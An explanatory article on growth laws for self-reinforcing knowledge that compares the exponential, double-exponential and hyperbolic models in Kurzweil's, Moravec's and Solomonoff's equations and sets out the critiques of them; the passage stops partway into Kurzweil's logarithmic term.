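# Double-exponential growth from knowledge that feeds back into its own production

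## Growth laws and the words for them

A quantity grows double-exponentially when its logarithm grows exponentially. For example, if a quantity rises from 10 to 100 in one decade, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the third, its logarithm doubles every decade. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that technology improves exponentially because people use the more capable methods of one stage to create the next. He added that people put more resources into advancing a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of exponential growth also grows exponentially.

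The argument for double-exponential growth rests on feedback, but feedback alone does not determine how knowledge grows. Knowledge that helps produce more knowledge can grow at a slowing rate, exponentially, double-exponentially, or so fast that the equations reach infinity in a finite time. Which of these happens depends on the assumptions about the feedback.

### Feedback equations

The simplest equation for feedback is dx/dt = f(x), where x is the current size of something, dx/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, and f is the rule that determines this gain from x.

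Suppose x starts at 100 and gains 10 in the first year. Many rules could produce that gain. For example, the square root of x, a tenth of x, and x² divided by 1,000 all equal 10 when x is 100. If the gain is added once a year, after three years x reaches 131.5 under the square-root rule, 133.1 under the proportional rule, and 137.0 under the squared rule. An observer with slightly noisy measurements could not tell the rules apart.

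Over longer periods, the three rules give very different results. The table gives their exact solutions, with growth feeding back continuously rather than once a year. It also includes a fourth rule that uses the natural logarithm, ln x, which is the exponent to which e (about 2.718) must be raised to give x.

| Growth law | Gain per year, f(x) | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | √x | 156 | 210 | 1,225 |
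| Exponential | 0.1x | 165 | 246 | 14,841 |
| Double-exponential | 0.0217 x ln x | 170 | 270 | about 840,000 |
| Hyperbolic | x²/1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | no value: infinite at year 10 |

The growth rate, (dx/dt)/x, is the gain as a proportion of the present size. The four laws differ in this rate, though all start at 10 percent a year.

- In **parabolic growth** the gain is proportional to a power of x between 0 and 1, usually the square root. The growth rate falls as x gets larger. With the square root the solution is x = (10 + t/2)², whose graph is a parabola.
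- In **exponential growth** the gain is proportional to x itself and the growth rate never changes.
- In **double-exponential growth** the growth rate itself grows exponentially. The quantity is still finite at every date.
- In **hyperbolic growth** the gain is proportional to a power of x above 1. The solution in the table is x = 1,000/(10 − t), a hyperbola, which has no finite value at t = 10. Mathematicians call such a date a finite-time singularity, or a blow-up.

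Double-exponential and hyperbolic growth are both super-exponential, meaning that each eventually overtakes every exponential. Writers often conflate them. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord attributes this to the habit of modelling all feedback as a power of x, dx/dt = kxᵖ. With this rule, p = 1 gives exponential growth, and any p above 1, even 1.001, gives a singularity, where x becomes infinite in finite time. No value of p gives double-exponential growth, which requires a rule such as dx/dt = kx ln x. For large x, x ln x grows faster than x but more slowly than x to any power above 1.

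### Doubling times

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. At a constant growth rate it equals ln 2, about 0.69, divided by that rate, so a quantity growing continuously at 10 percent a year doubles every 6.9 years. Doubling times are often the easiest way to recognise a growth law in data, because measuring them doesn't require knowing the equation. The economist David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, uses them to show that the world economy has not grown exponentially over its whole history. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, as when a virus infects twice as many people every week. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas its earliest doublings must have taken millennia.

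In the exponential example, every doubling takes 6.9 years. Under the square-root rule, the first doubling takes 8.3 years, the second 11.7 and the third 16.6, each √2 times as long as the one before. Growth never stops, but the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

Under the hyperbolic growth law dx/dt = x²/1,000, x takes 5 years to grow from 100 to 200, then 2.5 years to reach 400, then 1.25 years to reach 800. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before it. The infinite series 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … sums to 10 years, so x doubles infinitely many times before year 10.

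In double-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks by a constant proportion each year, whatever the size of x. The doubling time at any moment is defined here as ln 2 divided by the growth rate at that moment. In the example, it starts at 6.9 years and shrinks by 2.1 percent a year, falling to about 3.5 years after 32 years and about 1.7 years after another 32. From one doubling to the next, growth accelerates much less than in the hyperbolic case. The first four doublings take 6.5, 5.7, 5.0 and 4.5 years, and each is shorter than the one before by a smaller proportion. The total time taken by successive doublings grows without limit, so x never reaches infinity in finite time.

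Kurzweil presented the evidence as falling doubling times. By his count, computing speed per unit of cost doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. These falling doubling times rule out a single exponential. They do not by themselves show that the growth is double-exponential, because doubling times also fall in a hyperbola and in a third kind of curve that people regularly confuse with the double exponential.

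### exp(t²) and exp(eᵗ)

Here exp(y) means e raised to the power y. The functions exp(t²) and exp(eᵗ) both outgrow every exponential and stay finite at every date. Only exp(eᵗ) is double-exponential, because its logarithm, eᵗ, is itself an exponential, while the logarithm of exp(t²) is t², a quadratic.

The growth rate of exp(t²) is 2t, which rises by the same *amount* in each unit of time, while the growth rate of exp(eᵗ) is eᵗ, which rises by the same *factor*. Ord gives the explosive-sounding example of an AI capability that grows 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after. If the pattern continues, the capability grows only as exp(0.05t²). A double exponential would need monthly growth of something like 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent.

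exp(eᵗ) soon becomes far larger than exp(t²). At t = 3, exp(t²) is about 8,100 and exp(eᵗ) is about 530 million. At t = 5, the first is about 7 × 10¹⁰ and the second has 65 digits. The doubling time of exp(eᵗ) halves at regular intervals, while that of exp(t²) halves each time t doubles, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. The feedback is also weaker for exp(t²), which solves dx/dt = 2x√(ln x), than for exp(eᵗ), which solves dx/dt = x ln x.

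The confusion goes back to the founding text, Kurzweil's 2001 essay. Its formula for computing power raises a constant to a multiple of t, then raises the result to a multiple of t again. The two exponents multiply, so the formula simplifies to an exponential of t², but the essay calls it a double exponential. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* also writes the solution of Kurzweil's model as exp(Ct²) and calls it a double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, correctly gives the solution of the same model as an exponential of an exponential. The model therefore does produce double-exponential growth, and the error is in the 2001 formula.

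Any such label also depends on the scale of measurement. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating. But Elo is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds of one beating the other. On that measure, the same progress is exponential. Taking logarithms likewise turns a double exponential into an exponential. A singularity is harder to remove, because if x goes to infinity on some date, so does ln x.

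### An equation for the production of knowledge

Economists who study innovation use a feedback equation with two inputs, which they call an idea production function:

dW/dt = δ N^λ W^φ

W is Kurzweil's symbol for the stock of useful knowledge, or the level of technology, which economists usually write as A. N is the research input, which can be people, spending on computers or AI workers. The constant δ sets the overall productivity of research.

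The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much the output of new knowledge rises when more research is done at the same time. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries. The value is lower if more people searching at once means that more of them find the same thing, which Jones and Vollrath call the "stepping on toes" effect in their textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth*.

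The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects further discovery. Calculus, the laser and the integrated circuit all made later researchers more productive, which pushes φ up; economists call this "standing on shoulders". But people may find the most obvious ideas first and leave the hard ones, as fishermen catch the easy fish in a pond first. This "fishing out" pushes φ down. φ is positive if the help outweighs the depletion, negative if the depletion outweighs the help, and zero if they cancel. Many papers write 1 − β in place of φ, so that β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

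If N is constant, the equation is the dx/dt = kxᵖ of the earlier examples, with φ as the power. Knowledge grows parabolically when φ is between 0 and 1, exponentially when φ = 1 and hyperbolically when φ is above 1. But research input seldom stays constant. With φ = 1 the growth rate of knowledge is δN^λ, so if N grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. The economist Charles Jones draws this conclusion in *Growth and Ideas* for a growing population of researchers, and Kurzweil reaches a double exponential the same way, with spending on computers in place of people.

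Knowledge can also raise the research input, as it would if better AI systems did the research. If N rises in proportion to W, dW/dt becomes proportional to W^(λ+φ). A singularity then requires only that λ + φ exceed 1, which can happen even when φ is well below 1. If φ is below 1, this condition is equivalent to r > 1, where r = λ/(1 − φ) is what economists call the returns to research effort.

### What a singularity in a model means

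The word "singularity" has at least two meanings. Kurzweil uses it for a period of change so rapid that it ruptures human history, and he adds that growth rates remain mathematically finite. Aghion, Jones and Jones separate the two ideas in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In a "Type I" explosion, which is where they place Kurzweil's expectation, growth rates rise without bound but are finite at every moment, as in a double exponential. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg complains that the shared word has led people to assume that any technological singularity involves a mathematical one, and so to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

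Equations of the second type need some interpretation, because nobody expects an infinite quantity of anything. The economist Robert Solow joked, as Roodman recounts, that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Some growth theorists treat this as a rule and accept only equations in which knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never started from zero at a finite date in the past. With a constant research input, only φ = 1 meets both conditions. A φ above 1 makes knowledge infinite at a finite future date, while a φ below 1 implies that it was zero at a finite past date, which in the square-root example above is twenty years before the start.

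Sandberg objects that a highly abstract model does not have to hold for all time, and this seems right. The exponential passes the theorists' test only because its absurdities take longer to appear. It describes the growth of a bacterial colony well until food runs short, and a hyperbola can be good in the same limited way. If some physical limit stopped the hyperbolic quantity in the table at 10,000, which the equation reaches at year 9.9, the equation could still have described a hundredfold rise quite well before failing in the last tenth of a year.

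The model must therefore fail by the singular date at the latest. Before then, some factor that the equation leaves out must become important, such as a shortage of resources, a delay in the feedback loop, or a ceiling on what is possible. The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, go further and hold that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They may be right, but the equation doesn't show what kind of change to expect, and the neglected factor may take hold long before the singular date, while growth is still unremarkable.

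## Kurzweil's equations for accelerating returns

Kurzweil's mathematical model describes computers that help people design better computers. He published it twice, first in the 2001 essay and then, with corrections, in the 2005 appendix. Both versions start with two quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is "world knowledge", Kurzweil's term for knowledge about designing and building computers. He first assumes that spending on computers is constant, and then lets it grow.

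### Constant spending

With constant spending, the model in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* has two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

The first equation makes computing power, V, proportional to knowledge, W, and the second makes the yearly gain in knowledge proportional to computing power. Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, whose solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the initial knowledge. V grows at the same rate as W. Kurzweil calls this a "regular Moore's Law", after Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

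A complete feedback loop, in which better computers produce the knowledge for still better computers, gives only ordinary exponential growth. If c₁c₂ is 0.05 per year, the doubling time for both knowledge and computing power stays at 13.9 years.

The 2001 version has a small flaw. It defines knowledge, W, as c₂ times the integral of V from time 0 to t, which makes W zero at the start. Without knowledge there are no computers to produce more of it, so the only solution is W = 0 at every date. The 2005 version avoids this by including the starting stock W₀.

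### Growing spending

Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computation. Because V is power per unit of cost, N times V is the total computing power that the money buys. The gain in knowledge is now proportional to this total, and spending grows exponentially from c₃ at a rate c₄:

dW/dt = c₂NV

N = c₃e^(c₄t)

Putting V = c₁W and the formula for N into the first equation gives dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W. Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of knowledge on the left:

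(dW/dt)/W = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)

The growth rate starts at c₁c₂c₃ and itself grows exponentially, at the rate c₄. It is also the rate of change of ln W, so adding it up from time 0 to time t gives ln(W/W₀), and the full solution is

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)(e^(c₄t) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives the same formula without the "− 1". At t = 0 that version equals W₀ times exp(c₁c₂c₃/c₄), so its W₀ cannot be the starting stock of knowledge. The two versions differ only by a constant factor, so their growth rates are the same at every date.

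The 2001 essay has the more serious error mentioned earlier, because its solution is an exponential of t² rather than a double exponential. The formula V = Ca(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), where the four Cs are constants, simplifies to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). It would be correct if spending started from zero and rose by the same amount every year.

The position of the brackets matters. For example, 2^(3²) is 512, whereas (2³)² is 64. A formula such as Cb^(Cc^t), with t only in the upper exponent, would have been a double exponential. The mistake did not affect Kurzweil's forecasts, because they come from a separate double-exponential curve fitted to data on computing prices.

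### A worked example

Suppose c₁c₂c₃ and c₄ are both 0.05. Knowledge then starts out growing at 5 percent a year, and so does spending. The table compares this case with two others in which knowledge also starts out growing at 5 percent. In one, spending stays constant. In the other, spending rises each year by 5 percent of its original level, which gives growth with t² in the exponent, much like the 2001 formula.

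| Year | W, constant spending | W, spending rising by a fixed amount | W, spending growing exponentially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 40 | 7.4 | 55 | 595 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,800 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 80 | 55 | 163,000 | 2 × 10²³ |

In the last case, knowledge has grown about 200-million-fold by year 60, while spending has grown only twentyfold. The doubling time of knowledge has fallen from 13.9 years to about eight months. With constant spending, knowledge grows twentyfold over the same period.

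All of the acceleration comes from the growth of spending. The growth rate of knowledge is c₁c₂N however N changes, so ln(W/W₀) equals c₁c₂ times all the money spent since the start. If spending in the example stopped growing in year 40, knowledge would keep growing at about 37 percent a year, and by year 60 it would have grown about a millionfold instead of 200-million-fold. If spending shrank exponentially, total spending would approach a limit, and so would knowledge.

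In the general equation dW/dt = δN^λW^φ, Kurzweil's model has δ = c₁c₂, λ = 1 and φ = 1. The result is very sensitive to φ. With everything else in the example unchanged, knowledge would grow about 43,000-fold in 60 years if φ were 0.9, and would become infinite in year 48 if φ were 1.1. The double exponential therefore requires φ to be 1, or extremely close to it, and the case for that value depends on the model's first two assumptions.

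### Is computing power proportional to knowledge?

*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* describes V = c₁W as a conservative assumption, because innovations usually multiply computing power and independent innovations multiply one another's effects. Kurzweil's examples are CMOS, a type of transistor circuit; pipelining, in which a processor starts one instruction before finishing the last; and the fast Fourier transform, an efficient algorithm for analysing signals. If each of these doubled computing power, the three together would multiply it by eight.

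This is a reasonable description of engineering, but it suggests a different equation. If every innovation adds one unit to knowledge and multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, power grows exponentially with knowledge. The roboticist Hans Moravec starts from that equation, V = exp(W), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In his model, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time when computers do all the research. Kurzweil's model avoids this because of the assumption he calls conservative.

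Counting innovations makes the difference easier to see. Nobody measures W directly, so we can choose its units and restate Kurzweil's model in terms of innovations that each multiply V by the same factor. The number of these innovations per year is then proportional to N alone. A million dollars of computing yields as many of them in 2000 as in 1950, although it buys vastly more calculations. The model therefore implies that when computers become twice as powerful, the next innovation takes exactly twice as much computation to find. Moravec's equations include no such increase.

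Some rise in cost is plausible, since engineers may make the easy improvements first. But Kurzweil's argument that innovations multiply doesn't explain why the cost should rise in exact proportion to computing power. If the cost rose more slowly, the model would have a singularity. If it rose faster, φ would be below 1, and exponentially growing spending would give only exponential growth in the long run.

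### Is new knowledge proportional to computation?

The equation dW/dt = c₂NV omits people's contribution to knowledge, so it implies that without computers there would be no new knowledge about how to build them. This is clearly wrong for the early part of the record. Moravec (1998), in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, found that mechanical and electromechanical calculators raised the speed of calculation a thousandfold over manual methods between 1900 and 1940. That is about one doubling every four years, at a time when calculating machines could do little to design their successors.

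Kurzweil (2004) points out in *Kurzweil's Law* that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas later engineers used workstations that worked out many details of the next generation. This supports the idea of a feedback loop, but it also means that c₂ has not been constant, because a given amount of computation contributed more to the design of new computers in 2004 than in 1950. An increase in c₂ could speed up growth even if spending never rose.

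An exponential record of growth also does not show that the feedback loop exists. In Moravec's equations, a constant number of people working without computers add to knowledge at a steady rate. Because each addition multiplies computing power, it grows exponentially, as in the ordinary Moore's law, without any feedback from computers.

Kurzweil also assumes that more effort brings proportionally more knowledge. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, under which the total number of first-rate scientific findings grows much more slowly, as the logarithm of total investment, so exponentially growing investment produces them at a constant rate. Second-rate findings may still grow in proportion to investment, and they may be useful, so the law does not settle how quickly computers improve.

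Finally, the model assumes that knowledge only accumulates. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* justifies this by the step-by-step way people collect algorithms and by the theory that the human brain evolved as a set of separate modules. But some knowledge about building computers does become useless. Kurzweil's own example is the vacuum tube, which engineers kept shrinking in the 1950s until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. Transistors then replaced tubes, and skill at shrinking tubes no longer improved computers.

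He holds that each such technology, or "paradigm", follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. As one approaches its limit, people invest in the next, so the series of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. None of this is in the equations, which have a single smooth W. The succession of paradigms is a further assumption, needed to keep φ at 1 when each technology runs out of improvements.

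### Why spending grows

Spending on a technology, which supplies the second exponential, grows mainly because the technology becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil notes that both the number of chips manufactured and the power of each chip have grown exponentially. He adds in the appendix that more powerful technology makes the economy grow, and the computer industry grow even faster.

Kurzweil (2007) says that spending on information technology grew by 18 percent a year in constant dollars for 45 years, even though buyers could get twice as much computing for the same money each year. He attributes this growth to new uses that appear when the price falls far enough. For example, an iPod would have cost $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and nobody would have bought one at that price.

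These figures allow a test of the model. Growth of 18 percent a year for 45 years multiplies spending by about 1,700. In the model, the growth rate of computing power is proportional to spending, so it should also have risen 1,700-fold. The doubling time, which was two years in the early 1960s, should therefore have fallen to about ten hours by 2007. By Kurzweil's count, the doubling time fell to about one year, so the growth rate only doubled. For the model to produce that result, spending would have had to grow by about 1.5 percent a year.

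One possible reply is that N should include only the computing used to design computers, which is a small part of the total. The loose definition of N makes this reply hard to assess. The appendix puts the resources available for computation at about a trillion dollars a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an AI forecasting group's reconstruction of the book's argument, cites a passage elsewhere in the book that puts yearly spending on computation at over a hundred billion dollars. The level of spending matters little, because adjusting the constants c₁ and c₂ can account for it. But a narrower N would help only if it had grown about a tenth as fast as spending on information technology as a whole. Otherwise, λ or φ must be well below the values that Kurzweil assumes.

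A second problem is that Kurzweil's equation for N does not match his explanation of why N grows. He says people spend more because computers get better, but in the equation N depends only on the date and would grow just as fast if computers never improved. Sandberg asks why N does not rise with W, and says that any positive feedback between them would give a finite-time singularity.

Sandberg's conclusion holds if N rises as any positive power of W, however small. In Kurzweil's figures for 2007, computing power doubles annually and spending rises by 18 percent a year. If the doubling causes the rise in spending, then N is proportional to V^0.24, and dW/dt is proportional to W^1.24. Starting from one doubling a year, computing power would then become infinite after about six years, in 2013. That didn't happen, so at least one of the assumptions is too strong.

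However, a weaker feedback would produce exactly the same double exponential without a schedule based on the date. Along the double-exponential path, spending satisfies N = c₃ + (c₄/c₁c₂)ln(W/W₀), so people would only have to spend a fixed extra amount each time knowledge doubled. (The appendix also derives a double exponential from a logarithmic "network effect", without any growth in N.) But Kurzweil's account of new markets opening up as prices fall suggests that spending responds much more strongly, which would lead to the infinite knowledge that he himself finds hard to imagine, given finite matter and energy.

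Spending also cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely. Spending of a trillion dollars a year, growing at 18 percent annually, would reach a hundred trillion, roughly the size of today's world economy, in 28 years. After that, N could grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy kept growing exponentially, W would still follow a double exponential, but much more slowly. *The "crisis of noosphere" as a limiting factor to achieve the point* (2014) objects more broadly that Kurzweil's law assumes unlimited resources and energy. Its simulations illustrate the limits by treating the Internet as a predator and electric power as its prey.

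Kurzweil replies to objections of this sort that the resources behind an evolutionary process are "relatively unbounded". He lists two, the growing order of the process and the "chaos" of its environment, which supplies new options. He expects limits on matter and energy to become important only after the twenty-first century. These resources may help explain why innovation continues, but N in his equations is money, not order or chaos.

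### The extension to biological evolution

Kurzweil applies the law beyond computers. In the appendix, he describes evolutionary change in general as doubly exponential and calls the formulas for its other aspects "similar". *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) describes how he took Moore's law as a template and extended the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. He places the origin of life, brains capable of abstract thought, human technology and the Singularity on one curve. In that paper's reading, this turned a reflection on computer hardware into a claim that the universe has a built-in purpose.

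Kurzweil's appendix defines V, W and N only for computing, so applying the equations to living things requires biological meanings for them. The nearest thing to W in Kurzweil's writing is "order", defined as information that fits a purpose. In biological evolution the purpose is survival. V might be the speed at which a population of a given size turns new mutations into useful adaptations, and N the number of organisms that reproduce, but these two definitions are guesses.

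N is the easiest of the three to measure, at least for living species, and it fits the model badly. A population grows exponentially only until it fills its habitat, as Kurzweil says of rabbits in Australia. Evolution has no equivalent of the investors who put more money into computing when the technology improves, and better-adapted organisms do not keep multiplying without limit. With N roughly constant, the equations give at most a single exponential. That would agree with the statement in *Kurzweil's Law* that order "increases exponentially", but not with the appendix.

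The link between V and W is also doubtful. Kurzweil gives two examples of evolution improving its own methods. DNA provided a record of successful designs, and the basic body plans of the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago, allowed later evolution to work on organs such as the brain. Both are plausible cases of feedback, but they are rare, large changes in how evolution works, and they don't show that each increase in order speeds up evolution proportionally.

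W is hard to measure, but genomes offer one approach. Kurzweil (2020), in *celebrating*, a collection of essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, puts the human genome at about 800 million bytes, or 23 million after compression. It compresses so much because it is very repetitive; one sequence appears 300,000 times. Compressed size measures information better than raw length does, but it does not measure order, because, as Kurzweil says, a better solution may involve less data. One modern genome is also only one data point, and testing a growth law would require comparable figures for many ancestors over billions of years.

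Kurzweil's evidence consists of dates. He says that the first steps of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and the evolution of *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Early inventions such as the wheel took tens of thousands of years. A "paradigm shift" took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years in 2001. He estimates that the time a paradigm shift takes now halves every decade.

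That estimate cannot apply to the whole history. If shifts took about three years in 2001 and the time had always halved every decade, they would have taken about 3,000 years in 1901. If they took 150 years in the year 1000 and three years in 2001, the time halved about every 180 years on average. Kurzweil allows for this by saying that the acceleration is accelerating. But if each shift multiplies capability by a similar factor, a double exponential requires a fixed halving time. His dates therefore imply faster growth than the double exponential in his equations.

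Kurzweil's plots depend on which events people choose to count. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) calls him a master of producing exponential, double-exponential and singular plots, but warns about how the data are selected. Recent events are better documented and seem more important to the people who list them, which could make change appear to accelerate even if it did not.

Sandberg describes how Theodore Modis and Kurzweil drew very different conclusions from the same list of evolutionary turning points, which Modis had collected from various sources. Modis assumed that the complexity each turning point added was inversely proportional to the time until the next one, so his measure of complexity came from the dates themselves. The best fit was a logistic curve, an S-curve that levels off, with the present about halfway along it. Kurzweil replotted the same data and concluded that the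 rate of paradigm shifts was doubling every decade.

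## Moravec's objections and Kurzweil's logarithmic term

Kurzweil's main model produces a double exponential only because spending on computers grows on a fixed schedule. Two earlier models of computers that speed up computer research need no growth in spending, and both reach infinity in a finite time. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published one in 1985, and Hans Moravec wrote the other in 1999. Moravec and Kurzweil then argued about the equations by email, and Kurzweil found a second way to derive the double exponential, using a logarithm instead of a growing budget.

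### Solomonoff's model

Most accounts of Solomonoff's model use a simple series. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and AI systems as capable as people take over the research. After two years their computers are twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, the two years' after that in six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … sums to 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

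The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion" and credits it to Solomonoff. The wording he quotes comes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later marked it obsolete. *Can Intelligence Explode?* points out that if the argument is right, Moore's law will break down by speeding up rather than by slowing down, as people usually expect.

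The four-year figure assumes that the researchers get faster computers only at the end of each doubling. If they benefited from every small improvement immediately, computer speed x would grow hyperbolically, following dx/dt = 0.35x², and would become infinite after 2.9 years.

The series does not appear in the original paper. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, models the number of researchers rather than their speed:

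dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both equal 1 at the start, when machines first match human researchers. R is the constant yearly spending on AI. If R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff sets A at 0.173, so that a community of the original size doubles x every four years.

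The first equation makes dc/dt proportional to x, and the second makes x grow at the rate Ac. So dc/dt itself grows at the rate Ac, and integrating gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive R. This takes 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.4 years if R is 0.01. (The figures in the paper are slightly higher.) Cutting spending to a hundredth makes the time until the singularity less than five times as long.

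Solomonoff thought the middle case was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. If costs halved every four years, ten thousand such machines would cost about $100 million in 2025, and spending $10 million a year would make R 0.1. The community would double in 5.3 years, reach ten times its original size in 9.8 years and a hundred times in 10.9, about six weeks before the singularity. He did not expect the community to become infinite, but he thought it would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years.

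The crucial assumption is that a given amount of research always improves computers by the same percentage. Solomonoff recognised that past improvements had needed radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and that for those still undiscovered "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Ord notes that Moore's law has in fact required more and more labour. On the other hand, Solomonoff suggested in an afterthought that a machine with n times the computing power might do much more than n times as much science, because its parts could share information far more fully than human colleagues can.

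### Innovations that multiply

Moravec's 1999 model makes the same crucial assumption in a different form. Each unit of knowledge multiplies computing power by a fixed factor, and computers produce all new knowledge:

V = exp(W)

dW/dt = V

Since V grows at the rate dW/dt, these equations give dV/dt = V², whose solution is V = −1/t. Moravec sets t = 0 at the singularity, so earlier dates are negative. Computing power is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −½ and 4 at t = −¼, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

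In the version that Moravec considered most realistic, people keep working at a steady pace alongside the computers. This changes the second equation to dW/dt = 1 + V, and the solution becomes V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1). Long before the singularity, V is almost exactly eᵗ, so computing power follows an ordinary Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people at t = −0.69, and the singularity follows at t = 0, after one doubling time of that earlier growth. If people alone had doubled computing power every two years, the singularity would come only two years after computers matched people's contribution.

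This version treats computing power as a full substitute for researchers. The economist Robin Hanson had questioned a similar idea in March 1998, in a discussion of Moravec's AI forecasts hosted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). Hanson asked why, if progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, we shouldn't give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest.

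Moravec defended V = exp(W) by arguing that independent innovations multiply one another's effects, but he called it "surely too optimistic". New knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker versions, which delay the singularity but don't remove it. Starting from W = 0, knowledge becomes infinite after 1 unit of time if V = exp(W), after 2 units if V = exp(√W), and after 24 units if V = exp(W^¼).

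### Kurzweil's chess argument

Moravec and Kurzweil discussed these equations between 1999 and 2003 with Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer who introduced the term "singularity". Kurzweil doubted that computing power grows as exp(W). He argued that exponential growth in computation produces only linear gains in knowledge, just as it has produced only linear gains in playing strength in chess.

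Strictly, this is an objection to Moravec's other equation, dW/dt = V, because it concerns how much knowledge computation produces. If right, it removes the singularity, which milder diminishing returns would not do. For example, if new knowledge grew only with the square root of computing power, dW/dt would equal exp(W/2), and W would still reach infinity in a finite time. A logarithm, however, cancels the exponential. If dW/dt = ln V and V = exp(W), then dW/dt = W, so knowledge grows exponentially and computing power double-exponentially, even with constant spending.

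That result assumes that the logarithm applies to the knowledge gained each year. If it applies instead to the total stock of knowledge, as in Rescher's law about first-rate scientific findings, growth can be slower or faster, depending on how many innovations each doubling of all the computation ever done yields. Growth is exponential if those innovations are just enough to double computing power, and there is a singularity again if they more than double it.

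Chess does not show which version is right, because it relates a program's strength to the computation it uses, whereas the model depends on how much computation it takes to find the next improvement in computers. Also, the linearity comes from the logarithmic Elo scale. Chess does illustrate how quickly a search can grow as it looks further ahead, which is a plausible reason for new ideas to take more and more computation to find.

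### When the number of computers also grows

Moravec could obtain a singularity without V = exp(W). Suppose that the power of each computer is merely proportional to knowledge, as in Kurzweil's model, but that the number of computers also grows in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power, which Moravec now calls V, is then W². With people still contributing at a steady rate,

dW/dt = V + 1 = W² + 1

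If W starts at zero, dividing by W² + 1 and integrating gives arctan W = t, so W = tan(t) and V = tan²(t). Both become infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Computers contribute as much as people when W = 1, which happens at t = π/4, halfway to the singularity.

In Kurzweil's notation, Moravec has made N depend on W, the change that Sandberg later suggested.

The computer scientist Hal Finney (1999), in *Re: Hans Moravec*, objected that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power. He expected diminishing returns, and losses from coordinating more and more computers and people. These effects would have to be large to prevent the singularity. Ignoring the human contribution, if new knowledge grew as V^λ, it would grow as W^(2λ), so the singularity would be prevented only if λ were ½ or less. At λ = ½, a hundred times as much computation would produce only ten times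 as much new knowledge.

Kurzweil's objection was more general. Sandberg quotes a passage from the correspondence in which Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory any equation where the growth of knowledge is proportional to knowledge raised to a power above 1. Moravec's W² does have a justification, because one factor of W comes from better computers and the other from more of them. But this justification holds only if the number of computers rises in direct proportion to knowledge, and Moravec gave no evidence for that.

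A much weaker response would also be enough. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and solved

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1 and a singularity at t = 1. An exponent of 1.1 puts it at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. As n grows, the solution approaches eᵗ and the singularity comes later, but it disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1.

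Past data could not rule out a sufficiently distant singularity. Suppose x starts out growing at 5 percent a year, so that one unit of t is 20 years. With an exponent of 1.01, x would be only half a percent above an exponential after 20 years, and its singularity would be 2,000 years away. No historical measure of knowledge or computing power is accurate enough to detect that difference.

### The logarithmic term

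Kurzweil's way out was to multiply W by a logarithm instead of raising it to a higher power. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* proposes

dW/dt = W + W ln W

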